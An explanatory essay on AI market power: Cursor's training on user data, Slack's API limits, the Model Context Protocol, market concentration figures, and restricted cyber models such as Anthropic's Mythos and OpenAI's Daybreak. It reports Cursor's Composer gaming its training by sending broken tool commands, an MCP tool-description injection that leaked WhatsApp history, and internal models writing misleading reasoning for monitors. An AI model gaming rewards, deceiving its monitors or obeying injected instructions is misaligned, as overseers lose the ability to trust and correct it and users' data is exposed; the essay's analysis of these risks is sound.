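0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so training pushes the model to make a suggestion only when it has more than a one-in-four chance of being useful, without anyone writing a rule about which suggestions are annoying. The data must come from the current version of the model, so Cursor had to release each new version, collect users' reactions and train again. Each round of release and data collection took an hour and a half to two hours. A company without many active users could not do this nearly as fast.

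The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but rejected fewer. If the old acceptance rate was 25%, for example, rejections would have fallen from 75 to about 54 for every 100 suggestions the old model made.

That is a useful improvement, but Cursor compared Tab only with its own earlier version, so the figures don't show that usage data put it ahead of competitors. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality, since people accept buggy code. Cursor had a related problem when it trained its agent model, Composer, on live use. Composer learned to send broken commands to its software tools on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded those attempts without penalizing the model. Cursor fixed this by counting those attempts as failures.

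Composer 2, released in March 2026, shows what a company that does not train models from scratch can do with this kind of data. Cursor built it by extensively training Kimi K2.5, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot. Nadella recommends a similar approach, in which a company adds its own experience to a replaceable general model. Composer gave Cursor an alternative if a supplier stopped providing its models. But if it had been good enough to replace OpenAI's models, SpaceX would have had little reason to negotiate for them.

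The tool a programmer uses affects what Anthropic can learn. When someone uses Claude through Cursor, Anthropic receives the prompts but may never learn whether the programmer kept the code. Claude Code can report that to Anthropic directly. Contracts and privacy settings limit what either company may do with the information, and Cursor says it does not train on the code of customers who turn on its privacy mode.

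### Slack limits access to old messages

Most companies keep their working records in software that someone else runs. Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, holds years of decisions and explanations that people never wrote down anywhere else. Glean and similar companies sell search tools and assistants that draw on Slack, email and shared documents. To make searches fast, they copied the messages in advance and built an index that could rank results from every source together.

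On 29 May 2025 Slack changed its API terms to forbid bulk export of messages and the use of Slack data to train large language models. It also limited apps sold outside its official marketplace to one request a minute when reading conversations, with at most 15 messages per request. Previously they could make about 50 requests a minute and get up to 1,000 messages in each. The new limits applied first to new apps and new installations.

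An app could previously read a company's 10 million Slack messages in about three hours and twenty minutes. At the new rate, it would need about 463 days. Apps in Slack's marketplace and a company's own internal apps were exempt from the lower rate but still had to follow the new terms. A customer with enough engineers could therefore build its own search tool, and the limits mainly affected companies that wanted to sell one.

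Glean told its customers that the change would hamper their ability to use their own data with their preferred AI product, The Information reported that June. Salesforce said it wanted to handle customers' data carefully as AI raised new questions about that data. Slack offered outside developers a different method, in which an app queries Slack and receives the relevant messages but may not keep them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity were among the first partners.

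Slack has a reasonable security argument for live search. A copied index can miss changes in permissions, so an outside tool might still show an employee messages from a private channel they have left. An outside company that stores messages from thousands of customers is also an attractive target for hackers. In August 2025, thieves stole login tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot, and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. But Drift was an approved app in Salesforce's own marketplace, so a rule that is strict only with apps outside the marketplace would not have stopped a theft like that one.

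Salesforce also sells AI search and assistants in Slack that compete with Glean's. Live search puts Glean at a disadvantage because Glean receives only the messages that Slack's search engine returns. If that search misses a relevant message, a better model at Glean cannot find it. Glean still kept growing, and in December 2025 it announced more than $200 million in annual recurring revenue, twice as much as nine months before. It draws on many sources besides Slack, and losing good access to one of them evidently did not ruin the product.

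### How the Model Context Protocol works

Before Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, an assistant usually needed a separate connector for each service it used. Ten assistants and fifty services could require 500 connectors. With MCP, each assistant and each service has to support only one common format, which means 60 pieces of software instead of 500.

Suppose the manager at the insurance company asks an assistant what the claims team decided last week about flood damage, and the answer is in Slack.

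1. The assistant's app starts a *client*, a small program that manages one connection. It contacts a *server*, a program that offers access to a service, in this case Slack.
2. The manager signs in to Slack and approves the connection. Slack gives the client a token, a digital pass that says what it may do, such as search messages but not post them.
3. The server sends a list of its tools. Each has a name, a *tool description* in ordinary language ("searches messages in channels the user can see") and a list of the inputs it needs.
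4. The app puts these descriptions into the model's prompt. The model picks the search tool and writes a request with the words to search for.
5. The app checks whether it has permission to go ahead, often by asking the manager. The client then sends the request.
6. The server checks the token, runs the search and returns the messages. The app adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer.

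The model never contacts Slack directly. The app and the server can each refuse a request, and an administrator at the insurance company can block the connection altogether.

The protocol's specification requires apps to get the user's consent before using a tool, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. Tool descriptions are another weakness because they become part of the model's prompt. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that a malicious server could hide instructions in a tool description and make an agent leak a user's WhatsApp history through a second, legitimate server. Brave found the same weakness in Comet. The protocol's shared format also makes it easier to connect an agent to a server that nobody has checked.

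### Who governs the protocol

OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google and Microsoft soon followed. Building on a competitor's standard is risky because the owner might change it to suit its own products. Anthropic addressed this concern in December 2025 by giving MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after many widely used open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Bloomberg joined them as top-level members.

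The foundation's governing board controls the budget, admits members and approves new projects. It leaves technical decisions to MCP's maintainers, engineers from several companies who review proposed changes in public. Lead maintainers can veto the other maintainers' decisions, and David Soria Parra, who helped create MCP at Anthropic, remained a lead maintainer when the protocol moved to the foundation. Anthropic therefore still has a lot of influence over the design, though it could not easily close the protocol or start charging for it. If the maintainers made a change that mainly helped one company, others could copy the open-source code and develop it themselves.

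### Whether an open standard reduces control

MCP weakens one kind of lock-in, because a company's connectors no longer tie it to one AI developer. If the insurance company builds a server for its own claims database, it can use that server with Claude this year and ChatGPT next year, so model quality and price have more influence on its choice. The company also decides who may connect, because the database is on its own machines.

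The effect is smaller with Slack. Slack offers an MCP server, but opens it only to apps from its marketplace and to a customer's own internal apps, the same two groups it exempted from the limit of 15 messages a minute. MCP standardises how an app requests data but doesn't require a service to provide it, so Slack can refuse a client that fully follows the standard.

A service can refuse an MCP client more easily than a browser agent such as Comet. An MCP client has to identify itself when it connects to Slack, so Slack knows which client it is refusing. Identification is good for security, and it also makes it easy for Slack to keep out a competitor.

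Safety depends on several companies. Slack can decide which messages an assistant may fetch, and the insurance company's administrator can restrict access further. Once the messages are in the prompt, the assistant's developer controls what happens to them, and Slack can rely only on its contract. OpenAI has a similar problem with Grok Build. OpenAI can refuse a dangerous request that reaches its API, but SpaceX controls the editor and therefore what programmers do with the answers.

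## How concentrated each layer of the AI market is

The disputes over WhatsApp, Slack and Cursor each concerned one company's control of one route to users, data or models. Market shares give a wider view, because a supplier that customers can easily replace has little power over them. Economists usually summarise the shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squared percentage share of every company in a market:

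HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. Under the 2023 merger guidelines, US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, down from 2,500 in the 2010 guidelines. They presume that a merger in a highly concentrated market is harmful if it adds more than 100 points. A merger of two companies with 21% of the market each would add 2 × 21 × 21 = 882 points.

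### Counting companies or countries

The result depends heavily on what counts as one competitor. In July 2026, Chinese models handled about 66% of the activity on the routing service OpenRouter and American models about 33%. Treating each country as a single competitor gives

66² + 33² = 4,356 + 1,089 = 5,445,

three times the threshold. Yet no single developer had more than 19%. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated an index of 1,149 from the developers' shares on 20 July, equivalent to almost nine equal companies. A customer who can choose between DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai has a real choice. A government that worries about dependence on China does not gain much from it.

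Akimitsu also reports an index by nationality, based on how many frontier models each country's developers released. It rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, but the 2026 figure covers only 23 models, released up to July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would produce that figure, and moving one model from the first country to the second would lower it to 5,198. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American ones 68, which puts the index between about 4,040 and 4,150. Concentration by country therefore increased, but the steepest part of the rise depends on few releases.

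### From chipmaking machines to the cloud

Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration increases towards the physical inputs. These are the figures as of July 2026:

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Data and main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | One supplier, so the index is at its maximum by definition |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 2025 market-research estimate |
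| AI processors | 86% (one company) | not published | 2025 analysts' estimate of the leader's share only |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2025 market-research estimate |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 2025 market-research estimate |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 2025 revenue from all cloud services, not just AI |
| Use of frontier models | 19% | about 1,150 | One routing service on one day in July 2026 |

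The missing index for AI processors must be at least 7,396, because the leader's 86% share alone contributes 86². The exact memory figure is uncertain, but this doesn't change the conclusion. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) gives SK Hynix and Samsung about 85% of the memory market together and Micron 15%, which would put the index at 3,800 or more.

The cloud figure is the least useful for judging concentration in AI because it includes revenue from ordinary websites and databases. A company can be large in those businesses with few AI processors to rent. Rhodium Group cites an estimate that the United States had 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in April 2025 and China 15%, but the estimate doesn't show which companies control that capacity.

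Rhodium Group compares blocs rather than companies, converting market shares into scores from 0 to 4 for China and for a "G7+" group that includes the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The G7+ group dominates semiconductors, cloud computing and applications, while China dominates critical raw materials and the manufacture of connected devices. Rhodium Group rates the two blocs as tied in models, although it also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to fourteen months since 2023.

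These scores help a government plan for a trade conflict. They are less useful for studying competition, because they count Amazon, Microsoft and Google as one side. A cloud market with three American rivals would get the same score as one with an American monopoly.

### Which models people pay for

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds more concentration among models than Akimitsu does. Du's index for paid access fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%. Du calls the 2026 level "moderately concentrated" based on the old threshold of 2,500, but it is highly concentrated under the current threshold. The datasets Du lists cover prices and model characteristics rather than sales, so it is unclear what the shares measure. The decline is plausible, since OpenAI had few serious competitors in early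 2023, but the exact level is unreliable.

Revenue shares would measure concentration better than token shares, and the difference could be large. Suppose ten developers each handle 10% of all tokens, giving an index of 1,000, and one of them charges ten times as much as the others. That developer earns about 53% of the revenue, and the revenue-based index is about 3,000. OpenRouter's figures could understate concentration considerably if the expensive American models earn most of the revenue.

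### Downloads of open models

The best long-term data cover downloadable models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing these models, from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. For the trends, they counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses.

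The researchers also calculated the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for maximum inequality. It reflects the whole distribution, while the HHI mostly reflects the largest participants. Both measures fell sharply and then began to rise again in 2025, whether they grouped downloads by model, developer or country.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Then Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, attracted thousands of hobbyists who published their own versions, and the large companies' share fell sharply. The recent rise comes mainly from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models, which had 14% of downloads in the year to August 2025.

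Concentration started low. The squared shares of that year's ten most popular developers add up to only about 460. However, the most popular, with 16.4% of downloads, was a community that repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. Crediting those downloads to the original developers would make the market look more concentrated. Longpre and colleagues do this in some analyses, and either choice is defensible.

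Rhodium Group, also using Hugging Face data, attributes 41% of downloads in 2025 to Chinese models and 31% to American ones, whereas Longpre and colleagues attribute 17.1% and 15.8% for the year to August. The two studies differ in both period and method. Rhodium Group counts more than 2 billion downloads of Chinese models in 2025 alone, nearly as many as Longpre and colleagues count for the whole site over five years. Longpre and colleagues also put more than half of recent downloads under unaffiliated users and international communities instead of assigning them to a country. Both studies put China ahead, which is about as much as the data can support, partly because a download may lead to millions of uses or none.

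Longpre and colleagues also found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Part of the fall probably reflects a change in what people download, since small models for sorting and searching text dominated the early years and their makers often used well-known public datasets. But the fall still weakens the open-weights letter's argument that outsiders can inspect an open model. Researchers can test how the model behaves, but without the training data they cannot easily check whether that data included benchmark questions or answers from a competitor's model.

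### Assistants and other applications

ChatGPT's app had about 995 million monthly users in June 2026, according to Rhodium Group, and ByteDance's Doubao came second with 324 million. The 20 most popular AI apps included eight American apps with just over 1.4 billion users in total and eleven Chinese ones with about 1.3 billion. These figures imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of roughly 1,650 to 2,100, though Rhodium Group does not calculate one. ChatGPT and Doubao contribute about 1,500 points, and the rest depends on how evenly users are spread among the other apps.

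That calculation assumes a single world market, but OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, where most of Doubao's users are. Among American products, ChatGPT has about 71% of users, which alone contributes roughly 5,000 points. Neither figure is exact, because people may use several apps and some Chinese apps are popular abroad. But for someone choosing an assistant in Europe or the United States, the American-only figure is probably more accurate.

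The ranking also seems to leave out assistants built into other products. Otherwise Meta AI, with its billion monthly users, would have easily ranked above Doubao. The omission matters because built-in assistants benefit most from control over distribution.

Rhodium Group expects that the companies that own business software platforms may decide which models their customers use. In 2024, 37 American companies each earned more than $1 billion from software subscriptions, for a total of nearly $240 billion. But Rhodium Group sees a threat to these companies, because cheap coding models let customers build some of that software themselves.

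### How experience makes switching expensive

Market shares do not show whether customers could leave. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) studies this question with a formal model. An established developer sells access to its AI model to the maker of an application such as Cursor. In a second period, a new developer offers an equally capable model at a low price, and the application maker can stay or switch.

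Two things affect its decision. Working with the first model has taught its staff how that model behaves and where it fails, which makes further work on it cheaper. But if the first developer published a lot of technical material, the company can reuse some of it with the new model. Let *Q*₁ be the work the company put into its application in the first period, *k* the strength of the learning from that work, and *η*₁ the openness of the first developer. The cost of reaching application quality *Q* in the second period is then proportional to

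- *Q*² / (1 + *kQ*₁) if the company stays, and
- *Q*² / (1 + *η*₁) if it switches.

At equal prices, the company stays with the first developer if the value of experience, *kQ*₁, is at least as large as the value of the published material, *η*₁. For example, if experience is worth 0.3 and the published material is worth 0.2, the company stays even though the new model is just as good.

The first developer can anticipate this. When learning is weak, it does best to be fully open, charge a high fee and accept that the customer will leave. When learning is somewhat stronger, it keeps the high fee but publishes less to make leaving harder. When learning is very strong, it charges a low fee and publishes more, because early use builds the experience that will keep the customer.

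A law that requires full openness can therefore backfire. In one of the paper's numerical examples, openness can range from 0 to 1.5 and the fee is either 0.5 or 2.5. With strong learning (*k* = 0.26), the developer chooses the low fee and an openness of about 1.41. Forcing openness up to 1.5 is just enough to make the customer leave in the second period, so the developer no longer has a reason to offer the low fee and charges 2.5 instead. The customer's first-period work on the application then falls from about 5.4 to 3.1. Second-period work rises slightly, from 13.6 to 14.1, because the new model is easier to adapt. Total welfare (the companies' profits plus the benefit to users) falls by about 3%.

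Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap". In the same model, though, a full-openness rule raises welfare when the developer would otherwise have published less to protect a high fee. The trap can also disappear if the customer can reuse its experience with another AI model, which is the aim of Nadella's advice to keep private tests and records. The calculation leaves out any safety benefit from disclosure. It also covers only public disclosure, and a developer that reports to a regulator in confidence doesn't necessarily help its competitors.

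Two other policies have mixed effects. A merger between the developer and the application company removes the fee between them, which helps when learning is strong. When learning is weak, the merger can do harm by tying the application to one model. A subsidy for using AI can lead the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy.

The assumption of equal capability is the biggest limitation for the question of whether model quality still decides who wins. Xu and colleagues leave differences in quality to future research, but a simple extension gives an idea of their effect. Suppose the new model is better, so that the same work on the application goes further by a factor of 1 + *g*. At equal prices, the company now stays only if

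1 + *kQ*₁ ≥ (1 + *η*₁)(1 + *g*).

With the earlier values of 0.3 and 0.2, the company stays unless the new model is more than about 8% better. If it is 10% better, the right-hand side is 1.32 and the company leaves. Quality still matters in this version, and switching costs determine how much better a competitor's model must be before customers move.

### Healthy competition or hidden dependence

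On an optimistic reading of these figures, many companies make good models, none of them dominates, and customers can switch. Rhodium Group agrees that it is hard to lock customers in to a model, since many businesses already run several at once. Marciniak sets out a more pessimistic reading, in which models that appear varied can still depend on the same cloud company, chip supplier or distribution platform.

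Suppose ten developers each have 10% of the market, but eight of them run their models on one cloud and two on another. The index is 1,000 for the developers and 6,800 for the clouds. An outage or a refusal of service at the first cloud would affect 80% of the market.

Chips fit the pessimistic reading much better than clouds do. OpenAI and Anthropic have used competing clouds to depend less on any one, but most of those clouds' AI capacity still depends on the same few chip suppliers. Even for chips, a high concentration index does not show how a company got its share. As Akimitsu notes, efficient companies can win customers without doing anything to weaken competition. If most buyers choose one company's processors because they are the best, the concentration in chips is evidence that the most capable product wins, though in hardware rather than in models.

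A dominant supplier's influence also depends on how much its product contributes to the final cost. Akimitsu cites an estimate that servers make up 60% of the cost of owning a large AI data centre, so a 10% rise in their price would add about 6% to the total. China produces 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that doubling its price would hardly matter, but cutting off the supply could stop production. Competition authorities can do little about China's control of gallium, or about the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

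Concentration also makes it easier for governments to enforce safety rules. They can count and track advanced chips and need to supervise only a few suppliers, whereas thousands of people may each hold a copy of an open-weight model. The US licensing rule for Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres relies on this.

Choosing between the two readings would first require each developer's revenue and the share of its computing that comes from each cloud and each type of chip. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) makes a start by tracing relationships among about 9,700 organisations through more than 13,000 public documents. The map can show that two developers share a supplier, but public documents omit private deals and often leave out the amounts, so a minor supplier can look much like an essential one.

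The other missing measure is how hard it is to switch suppliers. For clouds and chips, this depends on how many weeks a developer would need to move its work elsewhere and whether another supplier would have the capacity to take it. For models, Xu and colleagues propose an experiment in which application teams get different amounts of practice with one model, then adapt both that model and a rival to the same standard. If beginners need 130 hours on the familiar model and experienced teams need 100, beginners take 30% longer. If the same practice also cuts the work on the rival from 130 hours to 105, most of what the teams learned carries over, so their experience gives them little reason to stay with the first developer.

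## Project Glasswing: a developer chooses who gets its strongest model

Market shares count only the models that customers can buy. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model stronger than any it sold, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Instead, it chose about 50 organisations to use the model in a programme called Project Glasswing.

### Who got Mythos Preview

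Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because of its skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

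The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

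Two weeks after the launch, the National Security Agency had access to Mythos but CISA, the US agency that helps protect banks and power plants from cyberattacks, did not, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and it was unclear whether turmoil had slowed the agency down. The European Commission confirmed on 28 April that it had no access either, ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* reported. A vice chair of the US Federal Reserve said banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access, according to GARP, an association of risk managers.

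On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

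### Whether Anthropic exaggerated

Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model. The British government's AI Security Institute did test it, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up from earlier ones, with a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. But the institute could not tell whether the model could break into well-defended systems, as Tom Quinn of the news site Digit pointed out.

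In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on two skills, finding flaws and writing exploits (working attacks that use a flaw). To measure exploit writing, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% range: 3 to 13 months), at a level the trend would have reached around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

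The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing also funded a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it unaided. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

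This supports Anthropic's caution, because the clearest improvement was in the skill an attacker needs most. It also suggests that the organisations left out lost less than they feared, because they could already search their own code with other models, though they would have needed more staff time to check the results.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI also restricted access to its best hacking models. In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained for security work, to customers who passed identity checks, according to the security news site CyberScoop. Its programme, which became Daybreak, took applications from individuals as well as organisations. Anthropic had instead chosen partners based on how much others depended on their software. An independent researcher therefore had a better chance of getting access from OpenAI, although OpenAI still decided whom to approve.

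By August, Daybreak had two levels. Blue removed the filters that OpenAI ran around its general models, and Red gave access to models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often each version carried out advanced requests, such as getting past a login system. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, Sol with Blue access completed 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95%. Removing the filters barely raised the completion rate because Sol itself had learned to refuse these requests.

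The two models differed much less in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on one test of exploit writing, but Sol did better on another under that test's standard limit of 300 turns, or steps. Sol was also better at finding and reporting flaws. So Red customers mainly get a model that refuses less of this work.

### One model, two products

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing's members. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that Fable 5 otherwise performed about as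 well as Mythos 5.

A week earlier, Anthropic had said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release. It was able to release Fable 5 partly because it accepted less precise safeguards. It had described making safeguards both strong and precise as a major challenge, and it knew that Fable 5's classifiers would also catch harmless requests, including most questions about biology. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that some legitimate security work would be affected too.

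Both forms cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so approved customers paid nothing extra for the unrestricted one. Anthropic kept the two forms in later versions. On one science benchmark in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to Fable's safeguards.

The same system of classifiers and approvals decides what Anthropic can sell to whom. In October it replaced Glasswing's invitations with applications, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access:

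| Level | Work allowed | Who may apply | Approved users | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | 2 days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks and exploit writing | Organisations | 75 | 2 weeks, often longer |
| Specialized | Test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | No target |

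An approved attack-testing team at a large bank can have the model turn a known flaw into a working exploit to test a repair. Someone who works alone cannot do the same, because individuals cannot apply for the Red Team level. A small testing firm with neither a recognised accreditation nor a recent credit for finding a flaw can apply only if it has existed for at least a year and employs at least two certified testers. Anthropic has good reason to ask for such proof, but established firms will find it easier to provide.

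Approval normally covers only a company's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for its customers needs separate permission for each service, and Anthropic does not yet allow products in which customers can prompt the model. Anthropic also sells a competing product, Claude Security, which has used Mythos 5 since August to scan customers' code and suggest repairs. Customers see the findings but cannot direct the model, which Anthropic says makes misuse much less likely (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). That safeguard is sensible, and Anthropic is helping other security companies build similar tools, but those companies need a competitor's permission to sell them.

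Two of Anthropic's other safety measures have commercial effects. The classifiers divert suspected attempts at distillation, which makes it harder for competitors to copy the model. Anthropic also keeps records of all use of Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, even when customers reach them through another company's cloud. The records help it detect attacks spread over many requests, and it says it will not train on them. Amazon's Bedrock does not yet have a system that would store the records under the customer's control, so security teams cannot yet use the verification programme there. Anthropic has imposed its safety rule on Amazon and loses some sales as a result.

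### Time for defenders or an advantage for incumbents

Anthropic defends Glasswing on the grounds that it gave defenders time. In June the company expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The British estimate that open models trail by four to seven months in hacking makes that plausible. By early June Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck, so the number of repairs that reached users would be a better measure of what the programme achieved.

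On a critical reading, Anthropic gave large companies an advantage and got good publicity for it. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying for access, and argued that selective access let Anthropic and OpenAI keep dangerous abilities from attackers while still making money from them. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, four of the eleven launch partners, had also invested in Anthropic or agreed to. But these companies run much of the software that everyone else depends on, so a purely defensive programme would probably have included them too.

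Anthropic's later actions are more informative. It cut the price by 60% in nine weeks and offered Defense Access to individuals, with a target of two days for a decision. A company trying to sell a scarce advantage would be unlikely to do either. Anthropic also gave early access to both XBOW, a specialist security company, and much larger companies. But it took six months to open applications for Mythos itself, and most smaller firms had to rely on other models until then. Nobody has shown that these firms lost customers as a result. They could also apply to OpenAI, which limited the harm Anthropic's choices could do. Anthropic's power to choose winners depended on its capability lead, and it would have had little of that power if anyone could have downloaded an equally good model.

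Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions that developers may also be holding models back to control their spending or because they don't have enough computing power. There is some evidence of a shortage at Anthropic. When it launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, then to restore it when capacity allowed. Selling to a small group of customers at a high price would have suited a company short of computing power, whatever its other motives.

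Anthropic soon lost sole control of the list. The US government suspended both versions of the model in June. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relayed a report that partner lists now needed government approval. The White House disputed this.

### Models that stay inside the company

By late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had models far stronger than those they sold. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees no longer believed the stronger models could be released safely. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop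 training new ones.

A model can cause harm even if its developer hasn't released it. Mills reports that unreleased models caused several serious incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face. Researchers said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company might slow down or hold models back. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases.

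An internal model earns no money from customers, but it can help build the next model. In a leaked letter, the investment firm Situational Awareness estimated that Anthropic's own staff and systems accounted for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. It also estimated that more than 70% of the company's computing power went to training, experiments and internal use. If those figures are right, competing for customers is only part of what Anthropic is doing.

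### Patel's 90-day rule

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a waiting period before a developer may use a new model to help build a stronger one. On 2 December the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, suggested a stricter rule under which developers could not use a model to help build its successor until it had been public for at least 90 days. Developers could still take time to prepare safeguards, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research, to keep foreign competitors from using it for that purpose. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable was available to the public.

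Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow without such a rule. As progress speeds up, the same delay means a larger difference in ability. Releasing a model also takes work that does not help a developer build the next one, such as writing classifiers and preparing the model for cloud partners. The developer may also expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models. Patel thinks compulsory release would help researchers find alignment problems, show governments and the public what is coming, and stop the leading company from gaining too much power.

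His central argument is that building a successor is the most dangerous use of a model. If a developer's monitors cannot catch a customer making a bioweapon, they cannot be trusted to catch a group of agents secretly corrupting the next model's training data. He concludes that a developer should not be allowed to call a model too dangerous for the public and then use it to build its successor.

This is persuasive about monitoring, but public release and internal use carry different dangers. Some of the millions of people using a public model will try to trick it, while the main worry inside a company is what the model does on its own initiative. A model that can be trusted not to cause harm on its own could still be easy for a terrorist to misuse. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any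 request. Patel's rule would let a developer keep such a model private, but only if it gave up using the model to build the next one. A developer afraid of falling behind might release it anyway, and nobody could undo the harm if someone used it to make a biological weapon.

AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, agrees with most of the proposal but doubts that 90 days of public release without trouble would show that a model was safe to use for building its successor. The exceptions Patel allows make this problem worse. If the public version has classifiers and refuses advanced AI research, the public never sees the unrestricted model do the work that the rule is meant to make safe.

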